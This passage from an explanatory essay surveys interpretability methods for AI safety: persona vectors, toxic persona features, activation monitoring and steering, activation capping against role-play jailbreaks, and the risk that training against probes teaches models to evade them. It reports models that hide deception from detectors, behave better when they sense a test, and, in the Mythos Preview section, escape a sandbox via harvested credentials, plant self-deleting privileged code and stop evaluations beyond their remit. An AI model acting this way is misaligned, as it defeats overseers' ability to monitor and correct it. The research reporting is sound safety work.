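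It is less clear how well the score would work as a filter. The LMSYS experiment compared the highest- and lowest-ranked samples with a random selection, which does not show how many of the flagged samples were harmful or how much useful data a company would lose by deleting them. People often ask chatbots underspecified questions, so a developer would probably want to keep those questions and rewrite the answers.

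### Adding the bad trait during training

If a company has to train on flawed data, it can try to limit the damage. Chen and colleagues let models acquire a bad trait, then subtracted the trait's vector whenever the models generated text. This reduced the trait but also made the models less capable.

Their alternative, *preventative steering*, is to add the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to bring its output closer to the data. In the toy example, this would raise the sycophancy reading from 2.0 towards 3.6. If the researchers add 1.6 times the direction, the activations already have the reading that fits the data, so training has little left to change along that direction. When they stop adding the vector, the reading returns to about 2.0. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. In a real model, the result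 is less neat because training can also fit the data through many other changes.

In the experiments, preventative steering limited the bad traits with "little-to-no degradation" in general ability, as measured by MMLU, a common multiple-choice benchmark. That result is only weak evidence of how the models would perform in long conversations or on programming tasks. The developer must also have a vector for each trait that the data might instil, so the method doesn't protect against traits that nobody anticipated.

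### What Anthropic said about future use

Anthropic was cautious about future use and did not announce that it would use persona vectors to train Claude. It wrote that monitoring "could allow model developers or users to intervene" when a model drifts towards a dangerous trait, and concluded that persona vectors give "some handle on" where personalities come from and how to control them.

VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic "suggested that they will use this technique to improve future generations of Claude". The article supports this by quoting the sentence about having some handle on personalities, which mentions neither Claude nor any plan. The article was useful to companies that fine-tune open models because it pointed out that Anthropic had released code for computing the vectors and vetting data, but it isn't evidence of what Anthropic does with its own models.

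### OpenAI's search for changed features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's own model GPT-4o. They trained each copy on 6,000 questions with wrong answers in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. They then gave each copy 44 unrelated prompts, and a grader counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ten ideas, the copy trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

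To find out what had changed inside these copies, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from a middle layer of the base model, the version that has not yet learned to act as an assistant. They compared each feature's average activation on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features whose activation increased most. They then steered the models with each of these features, looking for ones that made the original GPT-4o misbehave when added and made the bad copies behave better when subtracted. This left ten strong candidates, which they interpreted by reading the texts that activated them most.

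The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call "toxic persona", responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives examples including a fictional villain and wartime pilots joking about shooting at a crowd. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

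This suggests an explanation for emergent misalignment. During its initial training on large amounts of text, the model learns to imitate many characters. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely to give bad car advice than a helpful one, so training on such advice strengthens that character and the rest of its behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found the same pattern in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for the source of the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This makes the explanation more credible for language models in general.

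### The toxic persona feature as an early warning

The toxic persona feature rose more in every misaligned copy of GPT-4o than in any well-behaved one. The researchers had selected the feature partly because it rose in nine of those misaligned copies, which makes the result less impressive.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data in different proportions and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each mixture. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the data was bad when the bad data was subtly wrong health advice, and at 75% when it was insecure code. But the toxic persona feature's activation had already risen substantially at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero.

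"Early" here refers to the amount of bad data. Each result comes from a different finished copy, so the experiment doesn't establish that the feature would rise first within a single training run. The copy with 5% bad data passed the misalignment test, so either the feature's rise was a false alarm or the test missed something.

In another case, the main misalignment test did miss something. Wang and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. It too scored zero on that test, although the toxic persona feature was more active than before. Other tests found that the model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The rise in the feature's activity would have given a developer good reason to keep looking.

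Wang and colleagues knew what problem they were looking for. To see how much the method depended on that, they repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 test prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features that had risen most, and a person could inspect a list of that length. However, the next step, checking which features affect the behaviour, still required the test. They also acknowledge that their fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the bad persona should have been one of the most prominent changes. A company's full training is longer and changes much more, and an autoencoder trained at the start may no longer describe the model well.

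It is also useful to monitor good features that weaken during training. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) ranked the features whose activity had fallen most in the misaligned copies. The top-ranked feature was most active where the assistant begins its reply, and restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every copy. Many such features caused little misalignment when suppressed in the original model, so they seem to protect against bad behaviour more than their absence causes it.

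Wang and colleagues found that a misaligned copy was easy to repair without using activations. They took a copy trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on correct answers. About 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the copy retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and some kinds of misbehaviour in a broader set of tests did not fully return to their original level. Tracking would therefore help developers notice that a model needs repair and check that the repair worked. Wang and colleagues caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove.

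OpenAI said its methods "could be developed into" an early warning system. This is a proposal, like Anthropic's post on persona vectors.

### Evidence from the training of Claude

Companies publish little about how they train their models' character. Lambert describes this work as mostly carefully selecting and generating training data, and writes that it was "largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid 2026". The most informative account of activation tracking is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company supplied only to selected partners.

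Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts from the model's post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It had already chosen SAE features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). For each transcript, it recorded a feature's highest activation and flagged the transcript if this value reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A Claude-based system then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded uninteresting groups, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception. Staff reviewed the most worrying groups by hand.

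In one flagged transcript, the model had to delete files but, because of a bug, had no tool for deleting them. It emptied the files instead. While it considered this workaround, a feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The solution was valid, but Anthropic was concerned that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as moral, and that this could spread to other behavior, as in emergent misalignment. An ordinary check of the result could easily have missed the problem.

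Anthropic writes that it sometimes mitigated problems this monitoring found, but "never used feature activations as a direct training signal". It says this was the first time it had applied the method at this scale. The later system card for Claude Opus 4.7 also reports monitoring of this kind. Anthropic explains how it used activations to monitor training, but it does not report how many problems the monitoring missed or how many flags were false, and the examples it published are ones where the monitoring found something.

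The features in this monitoring represent concepts and actions in individual transcripts. They are not persona vectors, and a flag does not measure whether the model's overall character has changed. Anthropic used persona vectors in a separate investigation of why early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering with vectors for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" made the model deliberate more and take fewer such actions. Anthropic also ran the base and final models on the same text and found higher readings for these traits in the final model.

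That comparison is the closest thing here to trait tracking in a company's own model. It covered only two points, before and after post-training, and was part of an investigation into a known problem, whereas a tracker would take readings throughout training and raise an alarm by itself. The comparison also isn't evidence of data screening. Anthropic traced some of the unwanted behaviour to particular training data partly by searching the data for key phrases and commands, which doesn't require activations.

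### What a developer would need to rely on a trait score

A developer can compare readings from different stages of training only if the direction keeps its meaning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose makers publish checkpoints, or copies saved during training. They computed vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous personas at 17 checkpoints. Vectors from only 0.22% of the way through the first stage of training could still steer the finished assistant. They found broadly similar results in a second model, Apertus-8B.

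Yet the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This may be enough for steering, but it is poor for measurement. If the model moved 10 units along the final direction, the early vector would register only 3. If it moved 10 units in a perpendicular direction, unrelated to the trait as the final vector defines it, the early vector could register as much as √(1 − 0.3²) × 10, or about 9.5. The vectors changed much less later in training, so a developer could limit the problem by recomputing them regularly. The developer would need to use the same prompts each time, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that different ways of eliciting a persona bring out different sides of it.

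A direction's effect on the model can change even when the direction itself is stable. In the same study, pushing the model along the evil or sycophantic direction had less effect after a post-training stage that used preferred and rejected answers. Anthropic likewise found in Mythos Preview that the causal effects of individual features often changed over post-training. A threshold that suits one stage may therefore be wrong for the next, so developers would have to keep checking readings against behaviour.

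Developers also need error rates from ordinary training runs, including ones where nothing went wrong. A company might add fiction with convincing villains to its data, which could well raise the toxic persona feature without making the assistant malicious. Monitoring more features also produces more false alarms. A threshold at the 99th percentile flags about 1% of harmless transcripts for each feature, so with 20 unrelated features, about 18% of harmless transcripts (1 − 0.99²⁰) would be flagged at least once. That is manageable if software sorts the flags and people read only the worst, as Anthropic did, but not if every flag stops a training run.

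Finally, developers have to decide in advance how to respond when a score rises. Under Anthropic's procedure, people review the rise and sometimes make a correction. A firmer rule might require staff to run extra behavioural tests after a rise of a certain size, inspect the newest data and return to an earlier checkpoint if the tests confirm a problem. However, a higher reading for a bad concept doesn't necessarily mean worse behaviour. When Anthropic moderately amplified a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in a transcript where Mythos Preview was hunting for passwords and other credentials, the model often identified the task as unsafe and refused to continue. A rise in such a feature could mean that the model is doing more dangerous things or that it has become better at detecting them, and a developer would have to read the transcripts to find out which.

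## Steering a model and training it on signals from its activations

A rise in a trait score warns developers that something may be wrong, but they can also use activations to change the model. Steering alters the activations while the model runs but not the weights, so its effect ends when someone switches it off. Training on activations uses measurements of them as a reward, and the resulting change to the weights lasts. Unlike steering, it carries the risk that the model may learn to evade the detector while keeping the trait.

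### The arithmetic of a push

The basic form of steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv.

Here h is the list of activations, v is a direction of length 1, and α is the strength, which is negative when weakening a trait. In the earlier probe example, the direction was (1, 0), and the activation (2.4, 0.7) scored 2.4. With α = −1, the activation becomes (1.4, 0.7), which scores 1.4, below the threshold of 2.0. The score always changes by α because v has length 1.

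Whether the reply changes depends on how the later layers process the new activations. If the direction tracks something that is only correlated with the trait, such as text length, the score will still fall to 1.4, but the reply may be just as bad. Researchers therefore choose the layer and the strength by trial, generating replies at many settings and grading them. A weak push may have no effect, while a strong one can produce activations unlike any that the later layers processed in training, which reduces the model's general ability.

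### Anthropic's experiments with Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024 Anthropic found millions of features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Strengthening this feature made the model talk about the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) announced a public version of the steered model, which was online for 24 hours in May as a research demo. The demo showed that a company can serve a steered model to the public, but nobody presented it as a safeguard.

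In October 2024, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* tested 29 features related to social bias and political views, each at nine strengths from −20 to 20. At strengths between −5 and 5, the model kept most of its accuracy on two knowledge tests, but outside that range its accuracy dropped sharply. The range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers.

Within the range, steering often worked, but not always as the features' labels suggested. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, but it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature about immigration changed that second share by only 3.9%. Anthropic's explanation is plausible: the labels came from the texts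 that activate a feature, and those texts don't necessarily show how the feature affects the model's output.

The best result came from a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance". Steering with it at a strength of 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the overall bias score by about 3%, without lowering accuracy on the bias test. However, in a small preliminary comparison, changing the prompt affected political answers about as strongly and specifically as steering did. A company that can get the same result with a sentence in the system prompt has little reason to do the extra engineering for steering. Anthropic concluded that anyone deploying a steered model should evaluate it carefully first.

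*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found similar side effects in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Steering with SAE features made the model refuse harmless requests more often and do worse on tests of factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a test question, so the lower scores must have come from some other effect of the steering.

### Capping the Assistant Axis

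Constant steering affects every token, including those that need no correction. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gentler method, activation capping, which acts only when a reading leaves its usual range. The conversation described earlier, in which Llama drifted away from its assistant character, comes from this study.

The researchers worked with three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each one, they subtracted the average activation for the characters it had played from the average for the default assistant. The result is the Assistant Axis, and a high reading along it means that the model is behaving like its usual self. Capping sets a floor τ under this reading:

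h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

Suppose the direction (1, 0) now stands for the assistant, and the floor is 2.0. The activation (1.4, 0.7) has a component of 1.4 along this direction, which is 0.6 below the floor, so capping adds 0.6 along the direction and gives (2.0, 0.7). The activation (2.4, 0.7) has a component of 2.4, which is already above the floor, so capping leaves it unchanged.

Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the middle to late part of each model. The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of readings from 912,000 sample responses, which is roughly the default assistant's average reading. Many ordinary replies must fall a little below that average, so capping adjusts them too.

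They tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Each told the model to play a character who would go along with a harmful request. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. The same requests without a character succeeded at most 4.5% of the time. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60%, which would still leave between a quarter and just over a third of the jailbreaks working. It did not reduce overall performance on four tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the best settings using the same jailbreaks and tests, so the figures may be slightly optimistic.

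Capping also helped in conversations where nobody was attacking the model. In one, a simulated user came to believe they were awakening a conscious AI and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen without capping told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." The capped version hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. The researchers gave both versions the same user messages, so the test doesn't show how a user would have responded to the more cautious replies.

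The axis measures distance from the default assistant, which is only loosely related to harm. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the default assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Asking the model to write in a distinctive voice also moves it away from the assistant end of the axis. A capped model might therefore write duller fiction, and none of the four ability tests would have detected this.

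The floor may also be wrong for languages other than English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set with English text do not transfer to other languages. If a model's normal state in some language lies below the English floor, capping constantly pushes it upwards, even when nothing is wrong. A company would have to set and test the floor separately for each language its customers use.

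None of this work reports a company steering a deployed model to make it safer. Lu and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, tested no frontier models and describe using capping in production as an open challenge. Anthropic does steer Claude in pre-release tests, to reduce signs that the model recognises it is being tested. A company could steer a deployed model without announcing it, and users who see only the replies would struggle to tell.

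### Goodfire's features as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Scoring is easy when a program can check the answer, as in maths. A long answer about history takes more work to score, because a grader has to look up every claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, proposed using a probe to supply the reward. A probe can do this if the model's activations already contain information about which of its claims are doubtful. They tested the idea on Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google.

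The researchers began with about 20,000 questions designed to elicit long factual answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and looked them up on the web. The researchers then trained two probes to predict Gemini's judgments from Gemma's activations. One finds the claims, and the other estimates whether each claim is a hallucination.

When the second probe flags a claim, the system prompts Gemma in a separate context to maintain, retract or correct it. Two further probes, also trained on Gemini's judgements, score the retractions and corrections. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic, so a garbled or irrelevant correction can't get a high reward. The researchers trained Gemma on this reward for 360 steps.

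The headline result is 58% fewer hallucinations, but that figure describes the trained model running together with the probes and choosing the best of 32 attempted corrections. It has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less without any help | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the answer make the rest of it more careful | 35 |
| Corrections resolve the flagged claims themselves | 13 |

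A developer who trained a model this way but served it without the probes should expect a reduction of about 10%, not 58%. Gemma without this training, but with the same monitoring and corrections inserted into its answers, achieved a reduction of about 31%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from monitoring and doesn't require training on a detector.

The monitor caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and 85% of its alarms were right. The model corrected 22% of the hallucinations the monitor caught, retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly.

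A big advantage of the method is its low cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps, and they estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,064. They still needed Gemini to label the data for the probes, however. The probes also worked better than asking Gemma to grade its own corrections. When the researchers drew 256 corrections for each hallucination from the untrained model and picked one, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher with the probes.

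Side effects were small. The largest drop on ten standard tests was two points, on MMLU. The trained model made about as many claims per answer (63.4, compared with 63.6 before), so it had not simply become vaguer. Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, with the same prompts and tools, so any systematic mistake could appear in both. The researchers checked samples by hand to try to limit this problem.

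### Subtracting an unwanted concept from the reward

A probe can also correct a reward that comes from somewhere else. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, some of whom also worked on the Goodfire paper, write the corrected reward as

r′ = r − λs,

where r is the original reward, s is the detector's score for an unwanted concept, and λ sets how much the score counts. Suppose a flattering answer earns 3 and a plain one earns 2.5, because the people who rated the answers liked flattery. If the flattery scores are 2 and 0, and λ is 0.5, the corrected rewards are 2 and 2.5, so training now favours the plain answer.

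Bhalla and colleagues compared this with three other remedies on Llama-3.1-8B. They first planted unwanted traits, such as overconfidence and avoidance of conflict, by altering the data for 5% of prompts in each of two training stages. The first remedy removes tokens that express the trait from the training data. The second steers the model towards the trait during training, similar to the preventative steering described earlier. The third, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction that asks for the trait during training and drops the instruction afterwards, so that the model learns to link the trait to the instruction rather than show it generally.

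All four remedies substantially reduced the planted traits, by amounts that varied with the trait and the remedy. Removing tokens was less reliable for broad traits that appear throughout an answer. The other three worked more consistently, so a developer who worries about rewarding a low detector score can choose a remedy that doesn't do so.

### The objection to training against a detector

Many AI safety researchers consider this use of interpretability dangerous. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes the best-known statements of the objection, then offers a limited defence of the practice. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", and in 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the Most Forbidden Technique".

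Suppose a company trains a model with a penalty whenever a lie detector raises an alarm. Training then strengthens whatever lowers the detector's score, because the penalty depends on that score and not on whether the model is honest.

When a company trains a model against a deception detector, the detector's score can fall because the model stops lying or because it keeps lying with activations that the detector no longer detects. There is good evidence that the second can happen. The performance of Apollo's deception probe fell almost to chance on models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie, although that training did not use the probe. Training against a probe adds a direct incentive for the same failure.

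The penalty falls equally whether the model stops lying or learns to lie in ways the detector misses. A low score after training is therefore poor evidence of honesty, and any error rate measured before training no longer applies. The company may then have a model that still lies and a detector that no longer reveals it. That is worse than skipping this training and keeping a working detector, because the company may release the model because of its low score.

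The argument shows that this can happen but not how often it will. That depends on which change training finds more easily, and the penalty is only one influence on it. Many training methods also discourage the model from moving far from its starting point. Bhalla and colleagues give the standard formula for the ideal result of such training:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, r(y) is the reward for that answer, β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model, and π*(y) is the probability of y after training.

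Suppose the starting model is 30 times as likely to give an honest answer as a lie that the detector misses. If both earn the same reward, the exponential terms are equal and the ratio stays at 30 to 1. Now suppose the lie earns one more point than the honest answer. With β = 0.5, the lie's relative probability grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the honest answer is still about four times as likely. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the lie becomes more than 700 times as likely as the honest answer. Training with the same detector could therefore favor honest answers or undetected lies, depending on β and on how much extra reward the lie earns.

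*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) studies a procedure in which a lie detector, trained on a small share of responses that are costly to label, reads the model's activations and influences the labels used to train the model. Depending on the conditions, the model learned either to be honest or to evade the detector. A more accurate detector, less exploration of unusual answers during training, and a stronger pull towards an honest reference model all favoured honesty. If the reference model already deceives, a strong pull towards it would preserve the deception.

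### Ways to keep a detector trustworthy

The simplest precaution is to keep some detectors out of training. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained models against probes for toxic language and tried three ways of keeping detection accurate: training against several probes at once, holding other probes out of training, and fitting new probes afterwards.

If a held-out probe still detects toxicity when the training probe no longer does, the model may have learned only to avoid detection by the training probe. If neither probe detects toxicity, the result is less informative, because two probes trained on similar data may rely on similar directions and fail together. Fitting a new probe after training avoids this problem but requires labelled examples from the trained model. People can label toxicity by reading the text, but hidden deception is much harder to label, since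 the company wanted the detector to identify it in the first place.

Repeatedly fitting new probes during training seems riskier than fitting them once at the end. Each new probe detects whatever trace of the trait is still readable, and the next round of training penalises that trace too. The model could finish training with a trait that no simple probe can detect.

Another precaution is to run the detector on a frozen copy of the model. In Goodfire's experiment, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processed the trained model's text, and the reward probes read the copy's activations. Training could not change the copy's weights, so the trained model could raise its reward only by changing what it wrote. It might still write corrections that the probes overrate. But when Prasad and colleagues later ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations, the probes picked good corrections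 about as well as before. They think this suggests that the model found it easier to learn the task than to evade the probes, though they acknowledge that more training could change this.

This evidence is encouraging, but it concerns hallucination, which is easier to verify than deception. A grader with web access can establish whether a date is wrong, so the researchers could check that the error rate really fell, but nobody can look up whether a model meant to deceive. A frozen copy is also less suitable for detecting deception. It can judge whether a claim looks false, but because it did not write the claim, its activations may not contain the intention of the model that did.

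Companies can avoid most of the problem by using detectors to filter data before training, as in the persona vector screening described earlier. The filter can miss some bad examples, but the model isn't rewarded for lowering the filter's score, so training doesn't directly teach it to evade the filter.

### What the companies say they do

The clearest company statement is Anthropic's, quoted earlier, that it never used feature activations as a direct training signal for Claude Mythos Preview. The readings still influenced training indirectly, through the corrections that staff made. A few corrections by people exert far less pressure than a reward calculated for every answer, but they still exert some, because the problems a detector misses survive if staff fix only the ones it finds.

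Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a similar principle for its alignment tests. The company did not train the model on any data or scenarios from those tests, or on examples of the most serious kinds of sabotage it tests for. It did use separate data to train against behaviours such as sycophancy. These commitments cover test material and do not set a rule for interpretability tools.

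Even a firm rule can fail in practice, as Anthropic and OpenAI both found with written reasoning, where the same objection applies. According to the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic does not train models in ways that directly encourage their reasoning to look a particular way. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate, much smaller one affected Opus 4.6 near the end of its training.

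Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, guesses that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours by inspecting a random sample of what the reward function received. It adds that Anthropic's case for the safety of its models did not depend much on reading their reasoning, so protecting that reasoning had not been a top priority. In its risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic admits to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It considers them minor at the model's level of capability but says that this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

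OpenAI disclosed that automated graders had received the model's reasoning in some of its training runs. A reviewer at Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The disclosure is about the text of the model's reasoning, so it doesn't settle whether OpenAI keeps its activation classifiers out of training. Google DeepMind says it uses misuse probes on Gemini, but that doesn't settle whether it keeps them out of training either, since a probe that screens users' requests could also supply a training signal.

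## Examining a model's activations before release

When training ends, a developer must decide whether to release the model. Most of the evidence comes from behavioural tests, which put the model in staged situations and grade what it does. These tests don't show why the model behaved as it did. A model may decline to blackmail someone because it is averse to blackmail or because it detected that the situation was staged. Anthropic has published the most detailed attempts to distinguish between such explanations by reading activations. These begin with the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* of September 2025, the company's first to use tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network.

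### From a worrying transcript to an experiment

An examination usually starts with transcripts. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audits, one model plays the users and simulates the tools while another grades how the candidate model behaves. Investigators pick out transcripts in which the candidate did something worrying, then run the text through the candidate again and record which SAE features are active.

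A long transcript activates thousands of features, and most of them have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic shortened the list with gradient attributions, which estimate how much each feature contributed to an outcome:

attribution = a × ∂m/∂a.

Here a is the feature's activation and m is a measure of the outcome, such as the log-probability of the command the model typed. The gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which m changes with a. Suppose a feature for Python code has an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.01, while a feature for avoiding suspicion has an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.2. The attributions are 0.1 and 0.8, so the less active feature probably matters more to the command.

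This calculation assumes that the network responds linearly, which is only roughly true for small changes. Investigators therefore test the shortlisted features by steering. They suppress or amplify a feature, rerun the scenario many times and compare how often the bad behaviour occurs.

When investigators suppress a feature to test its effect on behaviour, they should also change the activations by the same amount in a random direction, because any large change can disrupt the later layers. For example, a model might misbehave in 2 of 100 ordinary runs and in 10 of 100 with the feature suppressed. If the random change produces 9 bad runs in 100, the feature's label explains almost none of the increase, and the result is little evidence that the feature was preventing the bad behaviour. The investigators also need to check that the steered model can still do ordinary tasks, because a confused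 model may misbehave, or fail to misbehave, for that reason alone.

### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it seemed to be in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit. This made its good behaviour in those transcripts hard to interpret, which made this kind of experiment urgent.

Anthropic looked for features that had grown stronger during training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that these features included representations of "fake or suspicious content" and of "rationalism and AI safety". Both activated when the model read emails that Anthropic had written to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed such features, the model mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

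The most obvious explanation is that Sonnet 4.5 behaved better because it thought it was being watched. If so, the ordinary test results were too favourable. But suppressing a feature for fake or suspicious content could also make the model more gullible in general, since it needs something like that feature to recognise a phishing email or a user with a false story. A more gullible model would cooperate with more bad requests even if it had never been in a test. The feature's label doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because "fake or suspicious" covers both a staged scenario and a real fraud.

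Anthropic released the model and published the experiment with it. The later card for Claude Opus 4.5 covers training procedures and monitoring for *verbalised* evaluation awareness, meaning awareness that the model puts into words. So the company was working on the problem during training, at least through the model's text. The card also reports another round of suppression experiments.

In some alignment tests, Opus 4.5 left concerning information about Anthropic out of its answers, which might be deception by omission or just poor judgement about what to include. Anthropic followed up by monitoring features on these transcripts. But the card also has a section on the model's "internal conflation of roleplay with deception". If the model represents playing a part and deceiving someone in similar ways, an active deception feature can't establish which is happening. The difficulty with role-play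 that Smith and colleagues raised for probes therefore affects SAE features too.

### Opus 4.6, and two explanations for one result

By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic was investigating the model's behaviour with activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features, which it called practical tools for this work. An attribution graph maps which features influenced which others as the model produced a particular output. It can suggest that an answer depended on a certain intermediate step, whereas a list of active features would show only that the step was represented in the activations.

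Anthropic again suppressed representations of evaluation awareness and reran its behavioural audit. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse, but the effects on other tests were limited. Anthropic said the increase could mean that Opus 4.6 helps with harmful misuse more often in real use than its tests suggested. It also said that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the same check would protect against misuse in real use too.

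In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz says this alternative should not be so difficult to test. That seems right, since developers have real misuse attempts from earlier models' traffic, and they could first check that the new model doesn't take these for tests. If suppressing the representations makes the model more compliant on these requests too, the representations are doing something other than detecting evaluations, and the audit result is little evidence about hidden misbehaviour. If suppression has this effect only on staged requests, the worry is much more serious.

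Mowshowitz also points out that steering reduced the awareness of being tested that Opus 4.6 expressed, but had much less effect on the awareness it did not express. Such experiments are meant to show how a model behaves when it believes the situation is real. They don't show this if the model has only stopped mentioning the test, and a small rise in misbehaviour could then understate the real difference. A developer therefore needs a separate measure of unexpressed awareness to check whether the suppression worked.

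The finding made Anthropic's test results somewhat less reassuring about misuse, which is a reason to rely more on the classifiers that screen customers' requests. Anthropic did not present the finding as a reason to retrain the model or delay its release.

### Concealment and manipulation in Mythos Preview

The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a much longer section on the model's internals. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and found features it labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion", "security bypass" and "snooping and stealthy investigation", among others.

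Early versions of the model had done some alarming things, which gave the investigators plenty to examine. One searched for credentials through /proc, a part of Linux that exposes details of running programs, and used what it found to get around its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Another published a user's confidential code on a public web page. When someone asked the model to stop one evaluation, it stopped everyone's evaluations. Features associated with concealment, manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during such episodes.

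Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher, described some of these findings in a public thread. In one case the model needed to edit files it lacked permission to edit, so it planted code in a configuration file that would run with higher privileges, and designed the code to delete itself afterwards. TechRadar's *Anthropic detects strategic manipulation features in Claude Mythos* stresses that the internal signals did not always show up in the model's responses. Reading activations helps most in such cases. Self-deleting code might be meant to hide something or just to tidy up, and the model may say it was tidying up. An active concealment feature is evidence against that explanation.

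This evidence is easy to overstate. *Section 4a*, part of an unofficial online summary of the card, concludes that the interpretability work "confirmed" the features were active, and that the model "was aware its actions were deceptive". The features' activity was measured, but the claim about what the model knew depends on the labels being right. A feature called "concealment" could respond to the topic of concealment, to actions that an observer would find suspicious, or to the model's own plan to hide something. It is hard to see what the model would have hidden by putting code on a public page. Anthropic was more cautious, saying it was "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goals of its own.

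Steering results can give a label more support, but they can also be surprising. Anthropic computed emotion vectors, directions that grow stronger with emotions such as calm or frustration, and added them to the model's activations while it worked on tasks where it might do damage. Vectors for positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while vectors for negative emotions such as frustration could have the opposite effect. The reading for an emotion is therefore a poor safety score by itself. An intervention that lowered distress might make the model more reckless, and a developer would only find out by rerunning the behavioural tests. The vectors affect the model's choices whether or not it feels these emotions.

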